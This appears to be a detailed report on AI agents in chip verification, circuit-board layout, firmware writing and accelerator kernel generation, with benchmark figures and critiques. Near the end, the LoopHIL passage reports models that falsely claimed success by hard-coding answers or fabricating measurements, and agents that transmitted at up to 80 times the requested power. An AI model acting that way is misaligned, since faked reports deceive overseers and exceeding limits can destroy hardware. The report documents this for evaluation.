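The failure rate for individual runs was much lower, at 85 of 2,208, or about 4%. The number of designs that failed matters more for a chip, since a single reproducible error can be enough to require a repair. Most failures occurred under special circumstances. Memory delays caused 29, a reset in the middle of work caused 28, and starting from a partly filled cache caused 19. Only nine occurred with nothing unusual except a new sequence. The best DVBench agent also tended to leave these kinds of special circumstances out of its test plans.

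In 17 of the 85 failed runs, only the stored values were wrong, so checking the outputs over the same 32 steps would have missed these failures. Extending the output check to 48 steps detected all of them. Longer tests can therefore substitute for access to stored values, but they require more simulation. Even 48 steps covers only a few sentences of text. Over 256 steps, only 20 of the 69 designs handled all eight new sequences correctly under ordinary conditions.

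The public tests were a poor guide for the agents. When Wang and colleagues planted 48 faults in working designs, the public tests caught 3 and the complete evaluation caught 43. In the main tasks, 148 designs passed every public test but failed the final evaluation.

#### Waiting for the tools

A complete round of checks on the 0.8-billion-parameter reference design takes 162 minutes. Synthesis, which maps the RTL onto the chip's hardware, and timing analysis account for 31 of them. An agent with a 12-hour limit can complete at most four rounds, even if it does nothing else. An agent working on software may run its tests hundreds of times in the same period. Agents can test single layers between full rounds, but in one larger Qwen design that Wang and colleagues built, all the layers passed and the faults appeared only after integration.

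About a quarter of attempts on the main construction tasks hit a limit, usually the time limit, before the agent submitted anything. In a separate experiment with a small decoder that had to run for 16 steps, raising all the limits by half increased the number of accepted designs from 115 to 169 out of 288. So some failures reflect the limits more than the agents' ability. A faster model would help with the time limit only until the simulator took up most of the time.

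#### Building and improving the decoders

The agents succeeded in 48% to 79% of attempts to modify a working accelerator, depending on the task, but in 26% to 40% of attempts to build full-size decoders from only module interfaces and some arithmetic parts. Most companies reuse parts of earlier chips, so the results for modifying a working design may be closer to ordinary practice.

In a second set of tasks, the agent started with a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more of the FPGA's logic. Every output and stored value had to stay correct.

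| Agent | Accepted designs in the construction and adaptation tasks | Successful speed-ups | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
| Sol 5.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 49.8% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

The overall score is the product of the two success rates, each averaged over its tasks. The ranking differed between the two sets of tasks, with Opus 5.5 second in the first and last in the second.

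Successful attempts typically gained 12% to 17% in speed. But 571 of the 1,536 attempts, more than a third, ended without a correct design, although each had started with one. The agent submitted a faulty design in 194 of these cases and reached a limit with a broken version in the other 377.

### Why benchmark scores range from 97% to 17%

Software around the model can prevent that last kind of loss by keeping the best version so far. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Belgian research centre imec that works this way. A language model drafts up to five versions of a design, and ordinary software tests and ranks them. Versions that compile rank above those that don't, and versions that run are ranked by how many tests they pass. The model then diagnoses the failure in the best version and proposes an edit, which the software keeps only if it improves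 the rank.

Some repairs make a design worse before they make it better, so the system can follow a rejected edit for a few rounds on a temporary copy. If it gets stuck, it starts again from new drafts. Agents working on different tasks also share short records of what they tried and what happened. On one encryption circuit, an agent's first two edits failed. For the third, it used a record from a similar circuit, and that edit passed. The repair cost $1.39 in total.

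With the model Kimi K3, ChipArc solved about 89 of 92 tasks from Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), a benchmark that NVIDIA researchers released in 2025. In these tasks, an agent must write, modify or reuse RTL in a small code repository. In a separate run, ChipArc's first drafts solved 59 tasks, and its repair stage then solved 32 of the remaining 33.

ChipArc's score is high partly because it uses CVDP's official tests to rank its versions. The model can't read the tests, but it receives a limited account of each failure and can try again. In AIChipBench, the agent never learns the results of the hidden tests before its design is final. A company's engineers are in the same position as the AIChipBench agent, since nobody can give them the official tests for a new chip.

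ChipArc also checked whether designs that passed their tests were correct, by comparing them with reference designs where these existed and rerunning the tests with different random inputs. Of 448 designs that had passed the official CVDP tests, 31 (about 7%) were wrong. Only 216 had reference designs, so more may be wrong. The share in AIChipBench was much higher, at 45 of 69, but its decoders have far more stored values to get wrong, and each decoder had to pass 32 further runs.

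In October 2026, NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI tools for chip design, released a benchmark with a very different result. The best agent, which ran on Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, says the benchmark is hard because it covers the full design flow, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*.

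The benchmark, Build-A-Chip-Bench, gives the agent a description of the computing work that a chip should do. The agent has to choose an architecture, write the RTL and produce a layout with all its wires in place. CVDP tasks, by contrast, specify what each module should do and which files the agent may change. Wang and colleagues note that Build-A-Chip-Bench also grades the layout on power, performance and area, so a working but inefficient chip can score poorly. The 16.6% is therefore not comparable with ChipArc's 97%, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent finished one chip in six.

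A long flow also gives the agent more places to go wrong. It can correct an earlier stage, but first it has to trace the problem to the right one. A timing failure in the layout, for instance, may result from an architectural choice that looked harmless in simulation.

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) found a similar drop on a separate benchmark that runs from specification to layout. Six agents made 396 attempts at 24 digital and 9 analogue circuits. Of the final designs, 25.0% of the digital ones and 35.2% of the analogue ones met the functional, electrical and physical requirements. Agents often failed to account for how one stage affected another, lost working versions while trying to improve them, and struggled to repair faults even after diagnosing them. A rule like ChipArc's would save the working versions but would not solve the other two problems.

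## Laying out circuit boards

Designing an accelerator's circuit board resembles the last steps of chip design, but a board has fewer parts and can be manufactured much faster. A board maker can build and assemble a simple board in about a week, so a board respin takes far less time than a chip respin. AI tools can now route many small boards without errors, and the start-up Quilter has used its software to do much of the layout of a working computer.

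### From schematic to factory files

A hardware engineer first chooses the components and draws a schematic, a diagram of which pins connect to which. Pins that are connected together form a net. The engineer gets each component's voltages, currents and pin functions from its datasheet, because wiring a pin to the wrong supply can destroy a chip.

The next step is placement, which gives every component a position, a rotation and a side of the board. The product's case determines where the connectors go. Other parts have to be close together. The current a processor draws can jump within nanoseconds, faster than its power supply can respond, so engineers put small bypass capacitors next to its power pins to supply current until the power supply catches up.

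Routing then adds the copper connections, called traces. Traces of different nets can't cross on the same layer, so most boards have several copper layers, joined by plated holes called vias. Space is tightest under the processor. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), written with the company that built the boards, describes a processor whose contacts are 19.7 mils apart (a mil is a thousandth of an inch). Each contact has a pad 10 mils wide, which leaves 9.7 mils between pads. A trace 3 mils wide with 3 mils of clearance on each side needs 9 mils, so only one trace fits.

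Software can check such spacing rules in seconds. Checking the power supply means calculating how much voltage the copper loses between the converter and the chip. Checking signal quality involves timing and impedance. Memory signals that leave together must arrive together, so engineers add bends to the shorter traces, which is called length tuning. A trace's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it, depends on its width and its distance from the copper below. Where impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, part of the signal's voltage reflects back:

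reflected share = (Z₂ − Z₁) ÷ (Z₂ + Z₁)

Agents are starting to run these checks too. *Multi-Agent AI Systems for Autonomous Signal Integrity Analysis* (Manukovsky, Shlepnev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the board's geometry, tests it against the signal standards and writes the report without human involvement.

Finally, the engineer sends the drawings, drilling data and parts list to the factory. Engineers there check them for anything the factory can't make or assemble.

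### Placement and routing as an optimisation problem

Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, treat routing as a minimisation problem with a constraint:

minimise λ_w × (total trace length) + λ_v × (number of vias), subject to zero rule violations

The weights λ_w and λ_v set how much each millimetre of trace and each via count. If a via counts as much as 10 millimetres of trace, a direct 30-millimetre route that needs two vias to pass under another trace counts as 50 millimetres. A 45-millimetre detour on one layer is better for this net, but if it blocks another net, it may make the whole board impossible to finish.

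The usual goal in placement is to minimize an estimate of total trace length, under constraints that prevent overlaps and keep certain parts together or apart. Packing the parts tightly lowers this estimate but may leave no room to route the traces. *Component Centric Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one attempt to train a model to place components.

Real boards also have to stay cool, limit electrical noise and be cheap to make. These aims conflict, and Quilter's *Multi Objective Optimization and AI PCB Layout* (2026) argues that no single layout is optimal. An engineer has to decide which compromise suits the product.

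### Search, learned routers and language models

Most automatic routers follow hand-written rules. They search for a path for each net, and when a net has no free path, they remove some earlier traces and try again. FreeRouting, an open-source program, works this way.

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, trained a small neural network to route boards in KiCad, an open-source design program. At each step the network picks an action, such as drawing a trace towards a point or adding a via. KiCad works out the exact path and returns the updated board. The network's reward is the change in a score, Φ, which rises with completed connections and falls with violations, trace length and vias. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, the rewards for a board of T steps add up to

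(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

so the total depends only on the finished board. A trace that earns a reward now but blocks two later connections lowers the total.

Public board files show the finished routes but not the steps that produced them, so CADET generates its own training examples. Its software adds one pad at a time to an artificial board and keeps the pad only if a search can connect it without breaking a rule. This produced 100,000 boards, each with a recorded solution. The neural network first learned to imitate the solutions and then improved by trial and error. It routed 67.2% of 141 real boards completely and without violations, compared with 43.1% for imitation alone and 38.0% for trial and error alone.

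The team also tested rule-based routers and two language models, which used the same KiCad actions as the network:

| Router | Boards routed completely without violations | Connections completed | Time per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, best of three attempts | 79.8% | 95.9% | 48 seconds |
| CADET | 67.2% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| FreeRouting | 65.6% | 96.8% | 46 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.0% | 86.0% | 492 seconds |
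| KiCad Routing Tools | 27.7% | 78.3% | 3 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.0% | 47.9% | 336 seconds |

CADET does only slightly better than FreeRouting in a single attempt, and its boards need more than twice as many vias. FreeRouting also completes more connections, so an engineer may have less work left when it fails. People had routed all 141 boards without violations, but the benchmark excludes boards where the human routing had violations.

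General language models have improved quickly at this task. In PCBWorld, published in July 2026, GPT-5.4 failed on all ten boards of this size, even with five attempts at each. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 56% of the larger set in one attempt, with no special training in routing. On smaller boards, GPT-5.4 did much better with feedback, succeeding on 65% when it saw the result of each action, compared with 19% when it planned every action in advance and 2% when it wrote the board file directly.

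These tests leave out most of the difficulty of a server board. CADET's 141 boards have two layers and at most 100 pads each. Song and colleagues collected 292 larger boards for PCBWorld, with up to 2,103 pads and eight layers, but set them aside for future work. The score also doesn't measure signal quality. A board can pass every spacing rule and still fail because its memory signals arrive at different times.

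### Writing the schematic

Language models are better suited to the schematic, which requires reading datasheets and deciding what to connect. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested six models on 300 board designs, which they had to complete from a description and the components' datasheets. The model splits the system into modules, assigns components to them, connects each module and then joins the modules. Software checks the connections against rules and simulates the circuit.

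The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 78% on the connection rules and 68% on the simulations, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct overall. Models usually connected pins with familiar names correctly but had trouble with pins that can serve several purposes. In a design for a soldering station, a model wired a power transistor's control pin to another transistor in one module and directly to the microcontroller in a second module. Each connection looks plausible on its own, but the two conflict when the modules are joined. The conflict disappeared when the prompt made the model trace the signal through the whole system first.

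All six models are now out of date, and the jump in routing scores between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that 8.15% is a poor guide to current ability. Other projects make the output easier to check. *SchGen* (2026) and *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) both have a model write the schematic as code, and *PCBSchemaGen* adds structured verification.

### Project Speedrun

Quilter's software takes a finished schematic and searches for a layout. The trade magazine PCD&F describes the method as physics-driven reinforcement learning. An engineer enters the constraints, the software generates several candidate layouts, and the engineer picks one and cleans it up.

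Quilter's *Project Speedrun* describes the company's main demonstration, a small Linux computer based on an evaluation system from the chipmaker NXP. The computer consists of two eight-layer boards with 843 components and 5,141 pins in total. One board is a module that holds the processor, memory and storage, and it plugs into a baseboard that holds the connectors. Professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand. Quilter reports that its layout took 38.5 hours of human work and 27 hours of computation.

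Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) gives separate figures for the two boards, which differ in how much the software did:

| | Baseboard | Processor module |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted time for manual layout | 238 hours | 190 hours |
| Human cleanup | 12 hours | 26.5 hours |
| Computation for the final layout | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| Who placed the components | Mostly the software | A person, following the original design |
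| Connections the software completed | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that engineers spent much of their time on length tuning, because the software had not accounted for the delay that vias add. They also wanted wider copper for the power supply, which meant moving other traces to make room. On the baseboard, moving one inductor next to its voltage converter meant moving several neighbouring components.

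The computer booted Linux on the first try. According to Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), the memory ran at its full speed of about 3 billion transfers a second. The system also handled a camera, a display and network traffic at the same time without a reset.

### How well the time saving holds up

Dividing 428 hours by 38.5 gives the elevenfold speed-up that Quilter advertises. But the 428 hours are a quotation, which may include a margin for revisions, and nobody timed a manual layout of the same boards. In another post on the project, Quilter says that cleanup alone usually takes 70 to 90 hours on similar boards and took under 30 here, a speed-up of about three times.

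The 38.5-hour figure is also incomplete. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* calls it "end-to-end", but according to the detailed accounts it covers only cleanup. It excludes entering the constraints, planning the baseboard, fixing the module's placement and routing the first connections out from under its chips. If that work took another 40 hours, the speed-up would be about five and a half times.

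The 27 hours of computation cover only the baseboard. The module's final run took another 15 hours, after a long series of nightly runs during which Quilter's developers kept improving the software. Early runs completed only 60–70% of the connections. The advertised "less than a week" therefore leaves out the time spent getting the software to handle this module, and a customer with a new board of similar difficulty might face the same delay.

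NXP's design was also already known to work, so the project carried little risk of a schematic error, a common reason for board respins. PCD&F reports that companies often plan for three to five respins. Booting on the first try is good evidence that the layout was sound, but a new design would have had more ways to fail.

The baseboard is the more convincing result. The software placed more than 500 components on it and routed about 2,000 pins, and cleanup took 12 hours. Even if preparation for that board alone took 40 hours, the work would take less than a quarter of the quoted time. Quilter has released the input, the raw output and the final design for both boards, so other engineers can judge how much the cleanup changed.

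### What Quilter has tested since

In December 2025, Quilter listed the tests still to do: signal margins, electromagnetic emissions, heat and power, long-run reliability, variation across a larger batch, and PCI Express, a fast connection for add-on devices. It scheduled a live repeat of the bring-up for March 26, 2026. The agenda in Quilter's *AI‑Designed Computer System* included pairing each Quilter board with its NXP counterpart, which helps identify the board causing a fault.

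According to the manufacturing article from August 2026, all ten pairs of boards powered up and ran, and one pair had been running Linux for three months without a restart. This is encouraging, but running one computer on a desk is a weak test of reliability in a hot car or data centre. The article gives no measurements of emissions or signal margins.

It does report that some traces on the module had a target impedance of 50 ohms, but that the manufacturer could achieve only 62. By the formula above, a signal passing from 50 to 62 ohms reflects about 11% of its voltage. Quilter argues that the memory tolerates this mismatch and that matching the signals' delays matters more. The memory works, which supports that argument, but a margin test would show how close the signals come to failing.

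The manufacturer raised 58 questions about the two boards before building them. Only ten concerned the physical design, and most of those came from confusion over which manufacturing process Quilter had ordered. The other 48 were about documents, parts and assembly. For example, the downloaded footprint (pattern of pads) for a replacement USB connector would have covered some pads with a coating that blocks solder. Faster layout doesn't remove the work of resolving these questions, and the 38.5 hours don't include it.

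Quilter concludes that its layout caused no more manufacturing trouble than a hand-routed board would have. It could have checked this, because the March agenda mentions working copies of NXP's boards from the same manufacturer. Counting the questions raised about those copies would have given a better comparison than any quotation.

### Tests of other commercial tools

Independent tests are hard to find for commercial layout tools such as JITX, in which engineers describe boards in code, and Allegro X AI, from the large EDA company Cadence. Most published comparisons come from companies with a product to sell.

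DeepPCB, which competes with Quilter, ran both companies' routers on three open-source boards with no manual adjustment. DeepPCB's tool completed 96–99% of the connections and Quilter's completed 82–94%. DeepPCB's took one to two minutes to produce a first result, and Quilter's took 15 to 20. On the largest board, which had 414 connections, DeepPCB's tool left about 12 for an engineer to finish and Quilter's left about 54.

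Anyone can repeat the test, since the boards and both tools are public. But DeepPCB chose the boards, and the ban on adjustment probably hurt Quilter, whose users normally enter constraints by hand. The summary also reports that Quilter used 44% more vias, but the listed totals are 456 and 355, a difference of 28%. DeepPCB, like the academic benchmarks, did not test whether the signals would work.

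The evidence on Flux, a browser-based design tool with an AI assistant, is even thinner. Altium says in *What is the Best Cloud PCB Design Software?* that Flux's assistant handles simple schematic tasks and that the tool becomes extremely slow on boards with many layers. Altium sells competing software and gives no measurements.

### How an AI server board differs

The Speedrun boards have eight layers, while boards for AI accelerators often have 20 or more. The extra layers carry more signals and much more power.

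A small processor like NXP's draws a few amperes, while an accelerator that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. If the copper between the voltage converter and the chip has a resistance of 0.0001 ohms, the voltage drops by 0.3 millivolts at 3 amperes, which hardly matters. At 1,250 amperes it drops by 125 millivolts, about 16% of the accelerator's supply voltage, and the copper gives off 156 watts of heat. Speedrun's engineers widened the power copper mainly for extra margin, but on an accelerator board its width and position can determine whether the chip works.

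The fastest links between accelerators also run much faster than Speedrun's memory. They carry about 200 gigabits a second over one pair of wires, which leaves about 10 picoseconds for each two-bit symbol, while Speedrun's memory has about 330 picoseconds for each bit. A signal crosses a millimetre of board in roughly 7 picoseconds, so a one-millimetre error in length uses up 2% of the time for a bit on Speedrun's memory, but about two-thirds of the time for a symbol if the error is between the two wires of a fast link. *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026) makes the same point about reflections, interference between traces and power noise, which are minor at low speeds but can determine whether a fast link works.

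## Writing firmware and starting a new board

When new boards arrive from the factory, nobody knows whether they work. A part may be missing, the chip may be faulty, and the firmware has never run on the real hardware. Engineers therefore start a board in a fixed order, so each step relies only on parts they have already checked.

### The order of a bring-up

Engineers first inspect the board for missing or reversed parts and for solder that joins neighbouring pads. Then, with the power off, they measure the resistance between ground and each rail, the copper that carries one supply voltage. A reading near zero usually means a short circuit, but the main rail of a large accelerator can measure well under an ohm on a healthy board, so engineers need to know the normal reading for that rail.

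Engineers then switch on the power rails one at a time, limiting the current, and check each voltage. The clock has to run at the right frequency, and the reset signal has to keep the chip from running until its supplies are stable. They next connect a debugger, a device that reads and controls a processor through a few dedicated pins. If it reads the right identity number, the chip has power and at least part of it works.

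The main memory doesn't work reliably yet, because the signals on its wires arrive at slightly different times. A small program inside the processor corrects for this in a step called memory training. For each wire, it might write a known pattern, read it back with 32 different delays and record which reads are correct. If delays 9 to 21 work, it picks 15, the middle one. A narrow range of working delays suggests poor routing or noisy power, even if the memory passes the test.

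A bootloader then copies the operating system into main memory and starts it. Linux usually needs a devicetree, a text file that lists the board's devices and their addresses. Each device also needs a driver, the software that operates it. Finally, engineers test all the peripherals, such as sensors, fans and network ports. Project Speedrun's computer booted Linux on the first try, but a new board can fail at any step.

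| Step | What an agent can do from text alone | What it can do with instruments | What needs hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Make a checklist from the parts list and drawings | Compare camera or X-ray images with the drawings | Handling and repairing the board |
| Shorts | Estimate each rail's normal resistance | Read the meter and flag odd values | Placing the probes |
| Power | Work out the order, voltages and current limits | Switch the rails, and stop if the current is too high | Wiring up the supply, replacing burnt parts |
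| Clocks and reset | List the expected frequencies and delays | Measure them with an oscilloscope | Attaching the probes |
| Debugger | Write its configuration | Read the chip's identity and registers | Plugging it in |
| Memory training | Take the settings from the datasheet | Run the sweep and adjust the settings | Changing the board if no setting works |
| Bootloader | Configure and compile it | Load it, read the log and revise | Setting switches |
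| Operating system | Write the devicetree from the schematic | Boot repeatedly and fix the errors in the log | Little, if power and reset work remotely |
| Peripherals | Write drivers and tests | Run the tests and compare the results with measurements | Plugging in cables, warming sensors, pressing buttons |

Most of the manual work comes before the debugger is connected. After that, an agent can often make many attempts without anyone touching the board.

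### A sensor that does not answer

In what engineers call hardware-in-the-loop work, the agent writes firmware, compiles it, flashes it (copies it into the board's permanent memory), reads the results and revises the code. The results may be a serial log, which is text that the firmware prints over a simple cable, or a recording from a logic analyser, which samples the voltage on several wires and shows each as ones and zeros.

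The SHT31, for example, is a common temperature sensor that connects to a processor over a bus called I²C. The bus has a clock wire and a data wire. Chips can only pull a wire low, so a pull-up resistor on each wire brings it back high. To reach the sensor, the processor sends a seven-bit address, 44 in hexadecimal, and one more bit for "read" or "write". The sensor acknowledges by holding the data wire low for the next clock pulse.

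Suppose the log shows "sensor not found". The agent rereads its code and finds that the address, 44, matches the datasheet. But the logic analyser shows that the processor sent address 22. Some software libraries, including this one, expect an address already shifted one place to the left to make room for the read/write bit, so the code should have passed 88. The library treated the last bit of 44 as the read/write bit and sent the remaining bits, 22, as the address. After the agent changes one line to shift the address, the sensor responds. *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error with an adapter that shifts the address exactly once.

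Now suppose that the address is right, but the factory fitted a 47,000-ohm pull-up resistor on the data wire instead of a 4,700-ohm one. The log shows the same message. The wire's voltage, as a share of the supply voltage, rises as

1 − e^(−t ÷ RC)

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance of the wire and everything attached to it. If C is 200 picofarads, RC is 9.4 microseconds. At 100,000 clock cycles a second, the wire has about 5 microseconds to rise and reaches only 41% of the supply voltage. The bus requires 70% for a one, so the sensor can misread ones in its address as zeros. With the correct resistor, the wire would reach more than 99%.

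The logic analyser could mislead the agent here because it reduces every voltage to a one or a zero. It may show only a wrong address, which suggests a bug in the code. An oscilloscope would show the slow rise. Some oscilloscopes can start recording when a chosen address appears on the bus, which, as *Logic Analyzers & Oscilloscopes at the Bench* notes, saves searching through the waveform.

Firmware can hide this fault by running the bus at a tenth of the speed, which gives the voltage on the wire time to rise fully, so the sensor responds. An agent might reasonably stop there, since a thermometer doesn't need a fast bus. But every other device on the bus would slow down too, and the factory may have put the same wrong resistor on the whole batch. Someone has to tell the factory and solder on the correct resistor.

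Tool makers have started to sell this loop. Texas Instruments' *Smarter Hardware Debugging with CCStudio™* (2026) is a two-minute video in which a program runs but prints nothing. From a one-sentence description of the problem, the AI picks a pin, captures the signal with a logic analyser and traces the fault to the source code. The start-up BootLoop offers an agent that writes register tests from circuit board designs, according to Child's *BootLoop Unveils Tool Enabling AI-Powered Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* (2026). Kermarrec's *FPGA development with LiteX in the AI era* describes agents that build, load and probe designs on real FPGA boards. These accounts show that the loop works in chosen cases, but benchmarks are needed to measure how often it succeeds.

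### How well agents write firmware

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, had 126 cases with nine electronic components. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark that runs the firmware, has 598 tasks on four microcontrollers, the small processors that control simple devices. Everything is simulated, including 41 kinds of peripheral, but the agent compiles the same file it would flash onto a real board. Hidden tests then change the inputs and check the state of the hardware at set times.

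Eight models attempted every task with three levels of feedback. With compiler messages alone, 99.7% of the programs compiled and 79.9% passed. Letting the models run the program and read its serial output raised the pass rate only to 80.8%. When they could also change sensor values, press buttons and inspect components, the pass rate rose to 89.1%.

One task shows why the serial log helped so little. A light sensor had to switch between ultraviolet and visible light, but the agent had set a wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is also the normal reading indoors, so the log looked fine. The agent found the bug once it could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw that the reading was still zero. Logs from idle hardware can also do harm. Adding them to the compiler-only setup fixed 7.1% of results but broke 6.1%.

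The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of tasks with full feedback, at about three cents per task. Across all eight models, 43% of the remaining failures involved a bug that was visible in the agent's own simulator output. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs, a weakness that also appeared in the testbenches for chip designs.

The simulation seems faithful. Zhao and colleagues flashed 60 of the programs onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the simulator, including all 30 that had passed. Thirty is a small sample, though, so up to about 10% of programs that pass in the simulator could still fail on a board.

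Two other benchmarks test the application logic that runs above the hardware. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) used five control tasks on a simulated ESP32 microcontroller, such as keeping a tank's level within limits even when sensor data stops arriving. In the main setting, where agents had to write their own tests and could submit only once, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs. An open model that fits on one desktop graphics card passed 9. Companies that won't send their firmware to an outside service could run such a model themselves. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) collected 5,142 samples of application code and found that success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Translating code from the HarmonyOS operating system to another, RT-Thread, succeeded only about 17% of the time.

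Drivers are the part of firmware closest to bring-up. Yang and colleagues had an agent write drivers for ten devices with and without DS2Agent, which turns each datasheet into a structured model of the device. With DS2Agent, the average time fell from 737 to 25 seconds, but the comparison is unfair because DS2Agent had already produced the drivers before timing began. Timing also stopped when the code first compiled, rather than when the device worked. The slower figure may be more useful, since it means an agent using an inexpensive model went from an unfamiliar datasheet to a compiled driver in about 12 minutes.

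### Agents with real hardware

Tests on physical boards are smaller because people have to run them. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, 42 tasks on each of three boards. The model received no results from the hardware between attempts. People spent about 100 hours checking everything.

The model wrote code with no notes, with notes that another model had written, or with short notes by human experts. The table gives the tasks solved in at least one of five attempts:

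| Board and software framework | No notes | Notes by a model | Notes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega2560, Arduino | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| ESP32-S3, ESP-IDF | 31 of 42 | 27 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| nRF52840, Zephyr | 28 of 42 | 27 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

Arduino has far more public tutorials and examples than Zephyr, which probably explains much of the difference in the model's results without notes. The experts' notes almost eliminated that difference. But the experts wrote the notes after seeing the model fail on these same tasks, so the notes might help less on new tasks.

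*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a radio bench with a logic analyser and a power meter. Six models attempted four tasks, once with ordinary coding tools and once with LoopHIL, which adds ready-made instrument commands, expert notes, automatic checks and safety limits. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with ordinary tools and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, in which a commercial receiver had to accept the packets, one model succeeded with ordinary tools and five succeeded with LoopHIL.

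The paper's abstract attributes this gain to hardware-in-the-loop, but the agents had the same hardware attached in both cases, and LoopHIL made it easier to use. In a follow-up with the logic analyser, every agent with LoopHIL used the analyser, while only two of those with ordinary tools captured anything with it. Each model tried each task only once per setting, though no task completed with the ordinary tools failed with LoopHIL.

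Two of the findings matter for expensive boards. With ordinary tools, some agents transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power (19 decibels above it). A similar mistake with a supply voltage could destroy an accelerator, so the software that controls the instruments should enforce limits, as LoopHIL does. The two smallest models also falsely reported success in 7 runs with ordinary tools and 4 with LoopHIL. In some of these runs, they hard-coded the expected answer or generated the "measurement" in software. Shah and colleagues caught this by checking the raw recordings separately.

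All these experiments start with a board that is known to power up or with a simulated one, so they provide little evidence about the first steps of bring-up or about memory training on a new accelerator board.

### When the documents are wrong

Even with the experts' notes, Li's team had two unsolved tasks left, and better code would not have solved either. In one, a clock module that needed 5 volts made a 3.3-volt board unstable. The other involved a rotary knob, and models of that part differ in which direction counts as clockwise. The datasheets show the voltage mismatch, so software could catch it before anyone draws a schematic. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) reports 97.5% accuracy at such checks on seven designs with 34 datasheets.

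Reading the documentation doesn't help when the board differs from it. The one mismatch between EmbedGym and the physical boards involved a compass chip, the HMC5883L. According to its datasheet, the chip freezes its readings until the firmware has read all three axes. An agent's program read only two, so it failed in simulation, but it worked on the real board, which had a compatible clone without this rule. The same firmware would fail if the next batch of boards had genuine chips.

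Some modules sold as HMC5883L carry a clone, the QMC5883L, which has a different address and different registers. Even a correct driver for the HMC5883L will therefore get no response. An agent connected to the bus can quickly discover the mismatch by trying every address.

A change that causes no error is worse. One of DS2Agent's test programs disconnects a load when the current gets too high. Its sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor, and the firmware divides that voltage by the resistance to get the current. Suppose the schematic gives 0.1 ohms, but someone fitted a 0.05-ohm resistor without recording it. The firmware would then report half the true current, so a 3-ampere limit would not disconnect the load until the current reached 6 amperes.

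A model that codes well gets this wrong every time, because its firmware follows the schematic exactly, and any tests it writes from the same schematic will pass. Only a separate measurement of the current, or a person who remembers the change, can reveal the fault. Yang and colleagues limit the problem by recording the board's revision, keeping measured values apart from datasheet values and flagging an unexpected chip identity, though the identity check can't cover resistors, which have no identity number to read.

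### Kernels for a new accelerator

An accelerator that has booted still can't run an AI model without kernels, which are small programs that each run one computation, such as a matrix multiplication. A model uses many different kernels, and those written for one type of chip often run badly or not at all on another. Any company with a new chip design, such as OpenAI with Jalapeño, must therefore bring up the software as well as the hardware.

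Meta has published the most detailed account, about its own MTIA accelerators. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of hardware. If MTIA lacks a kernel for even one of the steps that prepare data for a model, Meta may have to run those steps on separate servers. In one case, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

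KernelEvolve treats the work as a search. It picks an earlier version of a kernel, and a language model changes it with the help of error messages, speed measurements and notes on the hardware. The system then runs the new version and scores it:

score = (time the PyTorch version takes) ÷ (time the new kernel takes), or 0 if the new kernel fails or its output is wrong

PyTorch is the standard software for building AI models. If PyTorch's version of a kernel takes 10 milliseconds and the new one takes 2.5, the score is 4. The search continues from promising versions until time runs out or the kernels stop improving.

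The KernelEvolve paper reports correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark, and for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three types of hardware. Development time fell from weeks to hours. Kernels for Meta's workloads ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, with the largest gain on one MTIA operation. The paper does not compare the kernels with an expert's best effort, and the PyTorch version may be slow on a new chip because few people have tuned it. An engineering post from Meta, also called *KernelEvolve* (2026), gives more informative figures for whole models. One advertising model handled over 60% more requests on NVIDIA GPUs, and another trained over 25% faster on MTIA.

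Some of this work can begin before the chip exists. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes TritorX, another Meta system, designed to produce working kernels rather than fast ones. It produced 481 kernels that passed all their tests, an overall pass rate of 84.7%. It runs on existing MTIA chips and on a simulator of future ones, so a new chip could arrive with much of its basic software already written.

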